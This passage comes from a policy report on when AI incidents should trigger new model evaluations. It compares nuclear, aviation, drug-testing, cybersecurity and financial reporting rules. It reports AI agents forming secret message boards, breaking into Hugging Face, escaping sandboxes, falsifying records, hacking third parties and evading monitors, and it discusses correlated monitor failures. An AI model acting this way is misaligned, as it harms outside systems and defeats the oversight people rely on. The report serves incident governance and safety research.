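But a list is less reliable for AI than for aircraft. The aviation list reflects many decades of flying, and aircraft designs change slowly. Before 2026, few people would have thought to list "agents build a secret message board". An AI list would have to cover events nobody foresaw, which would require some of the judgement that a list is meant to avoid.

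Ortega proposes instead that a developer write a "national security case", a type of safety case, before releasing a model, and that any event that weakens a claim in it count as an incident. This resembles the EU Code's rule on updating Model Reports, and it can cover unexpected events. But as Ortega acknowledges, it gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. The proposal also covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It leaves open which incidents the government should investigate.

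Another difference is that copies of a model are identical, whereas two aircraft of the same type have different crews, histories and wear. If one copy falsifies its records, every other copy may do the same in a similar situation. Investigators can therefore learn more about the other copies from a single incident than they usually could about other aircraft.

### Nuclear power: reporting an event and investigating it are separate decisions

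A US nuclear plant must report many events that never lead to a special investigation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets deadlines of one, four or eight hours for reporting events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

| Deadline | Examples of events |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency |
| 4 hours | The plant's operating rules force a shutdown; the company plans a news release about an event that affects health or safety |
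| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded; an event "could have prevented" a system from performing its safety function |

The words "could have prevented" make near misses reportable. If a fault would have stopped the plant from cooling its reactor, the company must report it even if the reactor never needed the cooling. But the company need not report a single component's failure under this heading if a backup in the same system was ready to do the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) also reduced reporting of events with little or no safety significance.

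The nuclear reporting rules have a useful exemption for activations of a reactor's protection system that happen during tests. An activation is exempt if it "results from and is part of a pre-planned sequence during testing". This depends on whether the event was in the plan, so the same standard would exempt attacks on ExploitGym's own targets but not the attack on Hugging Face. California's SB 53 instead exempts deception in a test designed to elicit it, which leaves room for argument about the test's purpose.

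#### How the NRC decides whether to investigate

The NRC can respond to a significant event with a special inspection, an augmented inspection team or, for the most serious events, an incident investigation team. Its directive *NRC Incident Investigation Program* (2023) defines a significant event as one that poses an actual or potential hazard to public health and safety, security, property or the environment.

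After an event at a nuclear power plant, inspectors first gather the facts. Staff then check the event against the eight screening criteria in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023). These include whether the event went beyond what the plant was designed for, disabled a safety function, repeated an earlier failure or involved unexpected interactions between systems. If the event meets any of the eight, an analyst estimates its risk.

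The main measure is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP). This is the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged, given that the event happened and given the actual state of the plant at the time. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from outside power. The core will be safe unless the emergency generators fail, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a separate cooling system also fails, with a probability of 1 in 100. If these failures are independent, then

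CCDP = 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000.

If the cooling system had been out for maintenance that day, the same storm would have had a CCDP of 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times higher, even though it still would not have damaged the core. CCDP thus measures how much protection was left, which is also one of the questions in Hong Kong's aviation test.

The NRC divides conditional core damage probability (CCDP) into bands at 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Below 1 in a million, the guidance recommends no additional inspection. The recommended response gets stronger as the probability rises, up to an incident investigation team. The options overlap so that officials can also consider how uncertain the estimate is. At 1 in 100,000 or above, the regional office must contact headquarters.

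#### A death at the Clinton plant

On November 14, 2025, a contract worker at the Clinton nuclear plant touched live electrical equipment and died. The accident disabled a transformer while another was out for maintenance, so the plant's safety-related circuits lost outside power for about 40 hours. All three emergency diesel generators started and supplied the circuits, and the reactor kept running at 99 percent power. The plant declared an "unusual event", the lowest emergency level, which alone required it to notify the NRC.

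According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *MD 8.3 Evaluation* (2025), the event met one of the eight screening criteria because it involved the loss of a safety function. An analyst used a computer model of the plant to calculate that the loss of power had added 1.77 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 5.6 million, to the probability of core damage over the 40 hours. This was below the threshold, and it stayed below when the analyst tried more pessimistic assumptions about the generators, which had run for longer than is normally assumed in the model.

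The NRC therefore decided against a special inspection and left the matter to its routine inspectors. If the risk had kept building up at the same rate, it would have reached 1 in a million only after more than nine days of power loss.

The NRC was deciding whether the event raised questions about reactor safety that routine inspectors could not handle. The backup systems had worked as designed, so the decision was less callous than it may look after a death. The NRC's reasoning was weaker in one respect. It did not yet know why the worker had entered the equipment, so it promised to reconsider if later inspections raised concerns about how the plant operated.

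#### What if nobody can calculate the risk?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can escalate its response to some events without calculating their risk. For example, it considers sending an incident investigation team if an event exceeds one of the plant's safety limits or if the event's circumstances are "sufficiently complex, unique, or not well enough understood". When analysts cannot reliably quantify the risk, the NRC tells staff to rely on such criteria and on their current understanding of the event.

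AI regulators would have to use this fallback nearly every time, because no accepted accident probability exists for AI. In Anthropic's figures, there was one incident in about 23,500 of the original test runs, but Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80 percent of the simulated ones. These figures measure different things, and neither is the probability of a catastrophe. But they differ by a factor of almost 19,000, compared with 1,000 for the NRC's highest and lowest thresholds. A developer free to choose its preferred figure could probably justify any response it wanted.

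Calculating a CCDP also involves multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 1 percent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions will get past both. If the monitors are copies of the same model reading the same evidence, they may miss the same actions, and the second adds almost nothing. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found no agent that tried to alert a human, which is a reason not to count copies as separate safeguards.

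The NRC's procedure is more useful than its numbers. Staff must record their reasons whether they order a special inspection or decide against one. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires no explanation if the Under Secretary decides not to order an assessment after an incident. The NRC also lists events that normally need no evaluation, such as an uncomplicated reactor shutdown or an isolated failure in a routine equipment test, but staff should still consider these events if other problems contributed to them or made them worse.

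An NRC incident investigation team has more independence than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. As far as possible, its members must not have played a significant part in licensing or inspecting the plant. They have 45 days to deliver a final report unless the NRC's executive director extends the deadline. They must also consider whether the NRC itself acted properly. An equivalent team for AI would need similar freedom to criticise whoever approved the model or the test.

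The NRC issued a new version of its inspection guidance in May 2025, according to the contents list of its *NRC Inspection Manual* (2026). The Clinton form, completed that November, still used the same eight criteria.

### Drug and alcohol tests: a fixed event sets off a fixed test

The closest precedent for an automatic trigger comes from road and rail transport. A US regulation, 49 CFR 382.303, requires employers to test commercial drivers for alcohol and drugs after only some crashes on public roads.

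| What happened | Must the employer test the driver? |
|---|---|
| Someone died | Yes |
| Someone needed immediate medical treatment away from the scene | Only if the driver receives a citation for a moving traffic violation |
| A vehicle was too badly damaged to drive away and needed a tow | Only if the driver receives such a citation |
| None of these | No |

If employers have not done an alcohol test within two hours, they must record why. They must stop trying to test for alcohol after 8 hours and for drugs after 32 hours.

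In the less serious cases, the citation links the harm to the driver. A truck driver waiting at a red light when a car hits the truck will probably not receive one, so there will be no test unless someone dies. A similar condition could screen out many harms involving AI. In the invented booking-system example, a condition about the agent's conduct would have saved the evaluators a month. But the decision to issue a citation usually belongs to a police officer, who works for neither the driver nor the employer, while after most AI incidents the developer makes the equivalent judgement about its own model.

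The railway rules, in 49 CFR Part 219, use higher thresholds. Railroads must test the whole crew after a major train accident, meaning one that causes a death, a release of hazardous material that leads to an evacuation or injury, or at least $1.5 million in damage to railroad property. Some collisions qualify at $150,000 in damage. Railroads do not test the crew if the accident was caused entirely by a natural disaster, vandals or trespassers.

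#### *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association*

Railway unions challenged an earlier version of these rules under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. A federal appeals court agreed that railroads needed some reason to suspect a particular employee before testing them. In 1989, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two.

Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion accepted that the tests were searches, but held that the government had a special need, beyond ordinary law enforcement, to keep railways safe. Train crews could expect less privacy in this area because they worked in a heavily regulated industry. The government also had evidence that, between 1972 and 1983, alcohol or drugs had played a part in at least 21 significant train accidents, which killed 25 people.

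Kennedy wrote that requiring individual suspicion would defeat the purpose of testing, because a crash scene is chaotic and an impaired employee may show no outward signs. Alcohol and drugs also leave the bloodstream steadily, so the evidence could be gone by the time investigators found a reason to suspect someone. Because the rules specified who had to take a test and when, railroads had little opportunity to single out particular workers.

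The unions objected that a urine test may detect drugs taken days before a crash, so a positive result cannot show that an employee was impaired at the time. The Court answered that even evidence of recent drug use would give investigators a lead. It added that a negative result would also help by pointing investigators to other causes, such as faulty equipment or poor training.

In a dissent that Justice William Brennan joined, Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that the Court had weakened the Constitution because of public alarm about drugs. Samples keep well if stored properly, so he thought the need to collect them quickly did not justify testing them without a warrant. Justice John Paul Stevens voted with the majority but doubted its claim that the tests would deter drug use. He reasoned that if the danger of a crash did not deter workers, the threat of losing their jobs was unlikely to.

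#### Would automatic tests work for AI?

The argument for testing without suspicion partly applies to AI incidents. After an incident, the people on duty often cannot tell whether a model acted on a mistaken belief or would have done the same without it. Anthropic could tell which was true of Mythos 5 only after running the model again. If Anthropic had needed good grounds to distrust the model before testing it, the company might never have found them.

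Marshall's distinction is even more useful here than it was for railways. A model's weights last, unlike alcohol in the body, but other evidence can disappear. Logs expire, developers rebuild the systems that an agent broke into, and some transcripts never reach the investigators. A developer could preserve the model, the logs and a copy of the test environment after every event on a broad list, and decide later which events justified an evaluation. Storage costs little compared with the weeks of expert work an evaluation may take.

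Automatic testing after a crash is a poor template for AI evaluations. A laboratory looks for the same substances after every crash, but an AI incident may call for testing whether the model lies about its work, attacks outside systems or coordinates with other agents, and no standard test covers all of these. A model might also change the result by recognising the test, which a driver cannot do.

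AI evaluators have one advantage over railroads, because one good evaluation of a model applies to every copy of it, while a railroad has to test all four members of a four-person crew. But to test for behaviour like that of the Hugging Face agents, evaluators would still have to run many copies together.

### EU cybersecurity: small incidents can add up

NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity directive. Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, adopted under it in October 2024, sets out when cloud providers, data centres, search engines and certain other digital companies must report an incident as significant. One criterion is that the incident has cost or could cost the company more than €500,000 or 5 percent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Other criteria include a death and the theft of trade secrets.

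Under Article 4, incidents that are too small to qualify separately count together as one significant incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the financial criterion.

Suppose a faulty update takes a large cloud provider offline in February, at a cost of €300,000, and the same fault causes another €300,000 outage in May. Neither outage is significant by itself, but together they cost €600,000, so the company must report them. It would not have to report them if each had cost €100,000, or if their causes were unrelated, because unrelated outages are not counted together.

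Repetition matters because it suggests that the company did not understand or fix the problem the first time. Companies therefore have to check for recurring incidents every quarter. Once an incident is significant, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. They also have to review their risk assessment, so a series of small failures can lead to a new review of the risks, though the regulation does not then require any particular test.

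AI oversight could use a rule like this. The repeated misuse of OpenAI's internal service before the Hugging Face break-in made a much stronger case for an evaluation than any single episode did. The episodes would probably have met the first two conditions of Article 4 but failed the third, because they had cost OpenAI little before the break-in. The financial condition keeps trivial computer faults out of the European system, but in AI it would also exclude low-cost warnings like these.

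Grouping incidents can also reduce the number of investigations. An authority that grouped them by cause could have handled all the disclosures that arose from Irregular's faulty test together.

Two features of AI make the European wording hard to copy. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so the same small mistake may happen twice within seconds, and the second occurrence would then mean very little. It would make more sense to count separate occasions, such as different tasks or test campaigns, and especially any recurrence after the developer thought it had fixed the problem. Developers also replace models so quickly that a pattern may begin in one model and continue in its successor, so the count should not restart with each release.

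The other difficulty is requiring incidents to have the "same apparent root cause". A cloud provider can often trace an outage to a particular update within days, but Anthropic could not do the same for its models' behaviour. If developers had to know the cause before grouping AI incidents, they would miss most patterns. They can see much sooner that several agents got round a restriction after hitting an obstacle, and that similarity is enough to justify looking for a common cause.

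## What happens when the trigger is too broad?

A broad trigger can fail even if every evaluator does good work, because each new evaluation takes time from the others. A developer with ten evaluators who each work 220 days a year, for example, has 2,200 working days to divide among all the incidents that meet the trigger.

| Evaluations a year | Working days for each | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
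| 20 | 110 | Rebuild the incident, vary the conditions and read the transcripts |
| 200 | 11 | Rebuild the incident roughly and try a few variations |
| 2,200 | 1 | Run the standard tests and file the result |

For comparison, METR and Redwood's three investigators spent about 18 working days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face break-in alone.

If the definition covers thousands of events, the team can't grow fast enough to keep up. It falls back on one standard set of tests, as the developer with 1,200 incidents did in the earlier example, and the results are nearly always the same as last time. A manager who has read 300 consecutive reports recommending no change will not delay a release to wait for the next one.

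The harm a broad trigger does depends on how much the quick tests miss. Suppose that ten of the 2,200 events would change a conclusion about the model if someone investigated them properly. A narrow trigger selects 20 events, including six of those ten, and the team has time to investigate properly and find all six. The yield, the share of evaluations that change a conclusion or a decision, is 30 percent. A broad trigger selects all 2,200 events, but if the quick tests catch only one of those ten, the yield is 1 in 2,200, or about 0.05 percent.

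False alarms make the broad trigger look even worse. If the standard tests wrongly raise a concern after 2 percent of the other 2,190 events, managers will see about 44 false alarms and one real one.

The broad trigger would do better, however, if the quick tests caught at least seven of the ten, or if the narrow trigger were so badly written that it selected none of them. So the argument against broad triggers assumes that quick tests miss a lot and that people can pick out the important events fairly well in advance. There seems to be no published measurement of either for AI incidents. Experience with company disclosures, data breaches, bank reports and workplace drug tests gives some indication of which parts of the mechanism occur in practice.

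### US companies report cyberattacks that do not matter to investors

Since December 18, 2023, most American public companies have had to disclose any cybersecurity incident they judge to be "material", which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. They have four business days from that judgement to report the incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form they use to announce important events between regular financial reports.

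Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* notes that in many of the filings from the first five months, companies stated that they had not yet decided whether the incident was material. In others, companies reported that the incident had caused no material harm. A cautious lawyer might well advise a company to file early, because a late filing can bring a penalty and filing early has little downside.

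Erik Gerding, who ran the division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that reviews company filings, responded on May 21, 2024, with *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024). He asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents and to disclose others under a different heading, such as Item 8.01, which covers miscellaneous events. He wanted to avoid confusing investors or diluting the value of Item 1.05 filings. If companies put everything under one heading, investors might confuse trivial incidents with serious ones. The statement had no legal force, but SEC staff sent 14 letters about particular filings between May 24 and July 26. According to Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting*, the staff generally asked why a company had used Item 1.05 for an incident that it described as having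 no material impact.

Companies changed their behaviour quickly. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) counted the filings up to the end of 2024.

| | Before the statement | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies filing under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies identifying a material impact in their first filing | 2 | 5 |
| Companies filing under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

The share of Item 1.05 filings that identified a material impact from the start rose from 12 percent to 56 percent. Companies still made about five disclosures a month, with 23 in roughly the first five months and 37 in the next seven. The SEC made the serious category more informative without losing the less serious reports, because it gave companies another place to file them.

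The numbers are small, and companies may also have become better at judging their own incidents with practice. There is no evidence that investors had begun to ignore Item 1.05 by May 2024, and 17 filings in five months were too few to overwhelm them. The SEC acted because it expected dilution, so the case is better evidence that people report too much than that readers then stop paying attention.

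One of the filings the SEC questioned also shows the risk of a narrow category. In July 2024, AT&T disclosed under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen records of calls and text messages for nearly all its customers. The company had not yet determined whether the theft was likely to materially affect its finances or operations, so the SEC staff asked why it had used that heading. AT&T argued that an incident could be material even if the company had no material impacts to disclose, and the staff disagreed. The staff's position may be right for a rule that protects investors, but a regulator that used the same threshold to decide which thefts to investigate could miss one that affected tens of millions of people.

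The SEC has since gone further with a different filing, proposing to abolish a notice that large shareholders must sometimes file when they lobby other shareholders, and that others can file voluntarily. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Modernizing Proxy Solicitation Rules* reports that about 80 percent of these notices in 2025 appeared to be voluntary, and that the SEC thinks the voluntary notices may obscure the required ones. Item 1.05 could also be abolished. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists responses from May to July 2025 to a petition to rescind it. Supporters of a broad AI trigger should worry, because once a requirement produces mostly unhelpful reports, its opponents have a good argument for removing it entirely.

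### European authorities receive 443 data-breach notices a day

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a much lower threshold for reporting than the SEC does. Under Article 33, an organisation that loses control of personal data must notify its national data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. An email sent to the wrong person can require notification if its contents are sensitive enough.

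The law firm DLA Piper's annual *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2025) found that the average number of breach notices had risen slightly, from 335 a day to 363. The 2026 edition found that the average then rose 22 percent to 443 a day, or about 162,000 a year. It was the first time the daily average had passed 400 since the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that would raise the threshold for reporting data breaches. Organisations would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to result in a "high risk" to people, and would have 96 hours to do so. According to EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the higher threshold has the support of both the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that receive these notices, and the European Data Protection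 Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. They think it would greatly reduce the burden on organisations without affecting the protection of personal data. datenschutz notizen's *Digital Omnibus Part 2* reports their opinion a little more cautiously, saying they expect no substantial effect on that protection.

The proposal is not law yet, so the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold still apply. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed on their position on the package. That position keeps the "high risk" threshold and the 96-hour deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Council must now negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not settled its own position by November 10. EU leaders hope to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027.

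The authorities' support is good evidence that many of the current notices do little to protect anyone, since the authorities would presumably want to keep notices that often led to useful action. But they also benefit from less paperwork, and their claim is a prediction. Under the new rule, they would also receive fewer reports of small breaches that share a cause, such as a fault in software that hundreds of organisations use. The evidence here doesn't show that an authority has already missed a serious case because of the volume of notices.

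### Why banks "cry wolf"

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a paper on money laundering by the economist Előd Takáts, explains how too many reports can leave an authority knowing less. It was published by the International Monetary Fund in 2007 and in a journal in 2011. Banks must monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the government, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate.

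Takáts makes five main assumptions:

- The bank knows more about its customers than the government does, but only the government can investigate and prosecute.
- The bank does not bear the full social cost of money laundering, so it needs an incentive to report.
- The bank is never certain whether a transaction is criminal.
- It must pay to monitor all its transactions before it can tell which are suspicious.
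- Nobody can later verify exactly what the bank knew when it made its decision.

The government can therefore fine a bank only when an unreported transaction turns out to be money laundering, and can't punish it for poor judgement.

A simplified version of the bank's decision explains most of the result. Let *c* be the cost of filing a report, *F* the fine for failing to report, and *p* the probability that the government will later prove that this transaction was money laundering. The bank files a report if the expected fine is larger than the cost:

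*pF* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*F*.

Suppose it costs a bank $50 to report a transaction. If the fine for failing to report is $100,000, the bank reports any transaction with at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a fine. If the government raises the fine to $10 million, that threshold falls to 1 in 200,000. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything. It then has no reason to pay for monitoring, because its reports no longer depend on what it finds.

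When banks send too many reports, investigators can find far fewer real cases. Suppose they have time to investigate 500 reports and must choose at random, because the reports don't show which cases are real. If banks send 1,000 reports and 60 concern real money laundering, investigators will find about 30 cases. If banks send 200,000 reports and 95 concern real money laundering, investigators will probably find none.

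Takáts tested the theory against the American record. Fines grew in the early 2000s, and banks filed more than 500,000 suspicious activity reports in 2005, about three times as many as in 2000. Over the same period, money-laundering prosecutions fell. The fall is consistent with dilution, but it could have had other causes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, investigators moved to counterterrorism and used some bank reports in cases that never led to a money-laundering charge. Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee for filing a report, both of which make banks more selective.

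An AI developer resembles the bank in that it knows far more about its models than any regulator. A large penalty for missing an incident could lead it to report every blocked command. But the fifth assumption is weaker for AI because agents leave detailed logs. An investigator could often use them to reconstruct what the developer had seen and judge whether its decision not to report was reasonable. A regulator could then punish bad judgement directly, which would reduce the incentive to report everything.

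The model also treats every report as equally alarming. If a developer can grade its reports and officials can check the grades, a large number of reports does much less damage. The SEC did a simple version of this by separating two kinds of filing.

### A test after every report can discourage reports

The same inequality predicts the opposite problem, too few reports, if reporting has bad consequences for the person who does it. Some employers, for example, drug-tested every worker who reported an injury. In the explanation accompanying a rule it published in May 2016, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) warned that such blanket policies deter workers from reporting injuries. A worker who hurt a hand might keep quiet to avoid a drug test, even if drugs had nothing to do with the injury.

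OSHA advised employers to drug-test workers after an incident only if drug use was likely to have contributed to it and the test could accurately identify impairment. It said testing would probably be unreasonable after, for example, a bee sting, a repetitive strain injury, or an injury from a machine that lacked a safety guard.

Employers worried that OSHA had banned most drug testing after accidents. On October 11, 2018, the agency issued a memorandum explaining that most workplace drug testing remained permissible. Employers could test workers to find the root cause of an incident that had harmed or could have harmed someone, but they should test everyone whose conduct could have contributed, not only the person who reported the injury.

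The 2018 version is the better model for AI because it links the test to the possible cause of an event rather than to the person who reported it. At OpenAI, any employee can flag a case of misbehaviour. If every flag led to a month of testing and a delayed release, an engineer might hesitate to flag something minor, and colleagues might resent the flag. The developer would be similarly tempted to report less to a regulator. It could also define its log entries narrowly or look less hard for incidents. Anthropic might have been slower to search 481 million transcripts if every event it found had required a separate evaluation.

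It is hard to tell how large this effect would be. In 2025, DLA Piper suggested that the slow growth in GDPR notices probably reflected organisations' fear of the investigations, fines and compensation claims that could follow. A year later notices rose sharply, although organisations still faced those consequences. Either the fear was weaker than the firm thought or something else outweighed it.

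A trigger that is too broad could produce too many reports or too few, depending on the developer's incentives. If reporting takes little effort and not reporting is risky, a developer will report nearly everything. If each report commits the developer to an expensive test, it will try to report less. A regulator could even face both problems at once, receiving thousands of reports about trivial events that are easy to test and none about ambiguous events that would take months to test.

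### How many AI incidents would a broad trigger catch?

AI incidents already number in the tens of thousands, Mills reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources who expected the figure to grow. The incidents happened both in internal testing and in the real world, although some later accounts mentioned only testing. They include successful and failed attempts by agents to bypass safeguards, create message boards, escape sandboxes, hijack websites and avoid monitoring.

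Some of the incidents OpenAI has disclosed caused harm or could have, such as when its agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Others are harder to classify. OpenAI's agents interacted with two SEC websites and with Census Bureau data in ways the company had not anticipated. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI did not consider any of these actions a breach, while Mills included US government sites among the targets of attempted hacks. A trigger that depended on the word "breach" would give different results depending on who applied it.

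Much of the total may come from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. At the 1.5 percent rate of attempted sandbox escapes in Anthropic's adversarial tests of Claude Opus 5.5, 100,000 such runs would produce

100,000 × 0.015 = 1,500 attempts.

If Anthropic spread those runs over a year, it would record about four escape attempts a day. If each attempt required a new evaluation, the company would have to start about four evaluations a day because of results from an earlier evaluation.

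The incident rate in ordinary use is probably far lower than the 1.5 percent found in the test, so multiplying 1.5 percent by the number of tasks that customers give Claude would probably greatly overstate the number of incidents. Even a much lower rate could produce many incidents, though, because customers set far more tasks than the test included. If they set 100 million tasks a day and only one in a million led to an incident, there would still be 100 incidents a day.

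Evaluators could cope much more easily with a trigger based on unauthorised access to real organisations' systems than with one based on every escape attempt. Anthropic's first search for such access found six cases in 141,006 test runs. At that rate, 100,000 runs a year would produce about four cases a year, compared with four escape attempts a day. The two rates come from different tests, so they don't show that one in every few hundred escape attempts leads to a real break-in.

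A single set of tests can produce many events. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes 19 actions that models took to try to hack third parties during UK safety testing. A rule that counted actions could require 19 evaluations, while one that counted test campaigns might require only one. In the same article, an OpenAI spokesperson says of a separate incident at Irregular that the tests had reduced safeguards and did "not reflect ordinary use". That is a fair reason not to treat the incident as an estimate of everyday risk, but a weaker reason to ignore it, since developers run many such tests themselves and the Hugging Face break-in began in one.

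### Are there enough evaluators?

Little public information exists on how many people are available to evaluate models after incidents, but the investigations of 2026 give some sense of the limits. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially allows eight weeks to study four incidents. At that pace, one team could cover 26 incidents a year. Anthropic would need about 58 such teams to study 1,500 escape attempts as carefully in a year.

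Nobody needs to study every attempt that carefully, but even the companies struggle to keep up with the incidents they consider worth investigating. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". The company was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs" (millions of gigabytes), according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. OpenAI can pay for more staff and computing power than any nonprofit evaluator, so money alone does not seem to be enough. People who can design a good test of an agent's behaviour are scarce, and they need access to confidential material.

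The US government has also reduced its ability to investigate related incidents. In January 2025, the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyberattacks. Mother Jones reports that the administration also eliminated a third of the workforce at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and has proposed further cuts. Investigators with experience of break-ins would have been useful in a year when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, even though neither body was set up to evaluate AI models.

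AI could relax this limit, as it did when METR, Redwood and Anthropic used it to read transcripts. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses language models instead of people to classify public incident reports by severity and other features. To check the models' accuracy, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight of them with two expert reviewers on 10 incidents.

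That sample is far too small to show whether a model would recognise the one unusual case among thousands. METR's analysis agents also sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, which is another reason for caution. Even so, a model that sorts incidents imperfectly could save people a lot of time, provided they check some of the cases it dismisses. Sorting is also easier to automate than the evaluation that follows, because people still have to decide what an incident might reveal and trust the result enough to delay or restrict a model.

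### The case for a broad trigger

Supporters of a broad trigger can point to aviation. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had mistakenly thought their clearance allowed them to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

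In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can confidentially report anything they think affects safety, however small. NASA runs the system so that people do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. Its analysts read the reports, remove identifying details and send out alerts about hazards. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally does not penalise them, though this does not cover crimes or accidents. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and airlines and researchers use them to find problems that no single crew could have spotted.

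AI developers have even better reasons to record small events, because their technology is newer and they know less about which events are important. The first note that an OpenAI agent left for other agents in May would have looked trivial to almost anyone, but it was an early sign of the message boards behind the attack on Hugging Face. A definition limited to injuries, large losses or proven deception would have excluded it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, defines incidents more broadly, as events that "did or could have caused harm".

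Recording small events also gives a company a baseline. Suppose agents disable their monitoring three times in October. That is more alarming if it never happened in September than if it happened 50 times, but a company that records only serious incidents cannot tell which is the case.

A narrow trigger also gives a lot of power to whoever applies it. If a developer evaluates only "surprising" incidents, it can decide that an embarrassing one was not surprising. OpenAI partly explained its silence about the German wiki by saying that the behaviour resembled cases it had already reported. A rule that required an evaluation after every incident would remove that choice.

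A low yield doesn't prove that a trigger is too broad, because the possible harm may be very large. If an evaluation costs $100,000 and might prevent a disaster that would cost $1 billion, it is worth doing even if the chance that it prevents the disaster is only a little over 1 in 10,000. At those odds, almost all evaluations would find nothing, and people would complain that they were a waste of money, but the developer should still do them.

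Most of these are good arguments for collecting a lot of information, but they are much weaker arguments for an automatic evaluation after every event. NASA does not order a flight test or re-examine the pilot each time it receives a report. The system works partly because people who file reports face so little trouble for doing so. If each of the 100,000 reports led to a test, the FAA would soon have the problem that OSHA described, and pilots would send fewer reports.

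The argument from cost is right about low yields, but it assumes that each extra evaluation adds to the total effort. When the team is fixed, a routine evaluation takes up time that somebody could have spent on a better one. A developer that accepts the argument should first hire more evaluators. It could then reasonably lower its trigger and tolerate more evaluations that find nothing.

The worry about discretion is harder to answer. Any selective trigger leaves room for a developer to ignore an incident that should prompt an evaluation, and a broad trigger makes that more difficult. But a developer that had to evaluate after every incident could choose weak tests instead. Outsiders would be less likely to notice a weak test than a missing one, because the records would show that the developer had complied.

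The number of voluntary reports in aviation does not show how often something happens, because people choose whether to send them. AI developers can largely avoid this problem because an agent's actions leave a record whether or not anyone reports them. Developers can search those records later for events that seemed unimportant at the time.

Someone still has to act on a broad record. Pilots' reports go to NASA analysts whose job is to look for hazards across the whole system. OpenAI would have needed someone whose job was to compare the June alert about the message board with what colleagues had seen in May, and who had the authority to stop the tests.

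## How much does repeating a test tell us?

A developer that reruns its standard tests after every incident collects more data each time, but it would need a huge number of runs to rule out a rare failure. Evaluators usually learn less from ten runs of one scenario than from one run each of ten different scenarios. Tests can also become less informative as developers adjust their models to pass them.

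### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time it does a task, and evaluators run it *n* times. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 percent when

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains that engineers have long certified mechanical and electrical equipment this way.

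For a popular AI model, this is a weak guarantee. If people give the model 10 million tasks a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still mean almost 10,000 failures a day. To be confident that failures would average no more than one a day, evaluators would need about 30 million clean runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that developers can miss failures this rare even if their test tasks closely resemble real use. It proposes measuring how likely each test query is to produce a failure, even when the probability is tiny, and using those measurements to forecast the worst cases among a much larger number of real queries.

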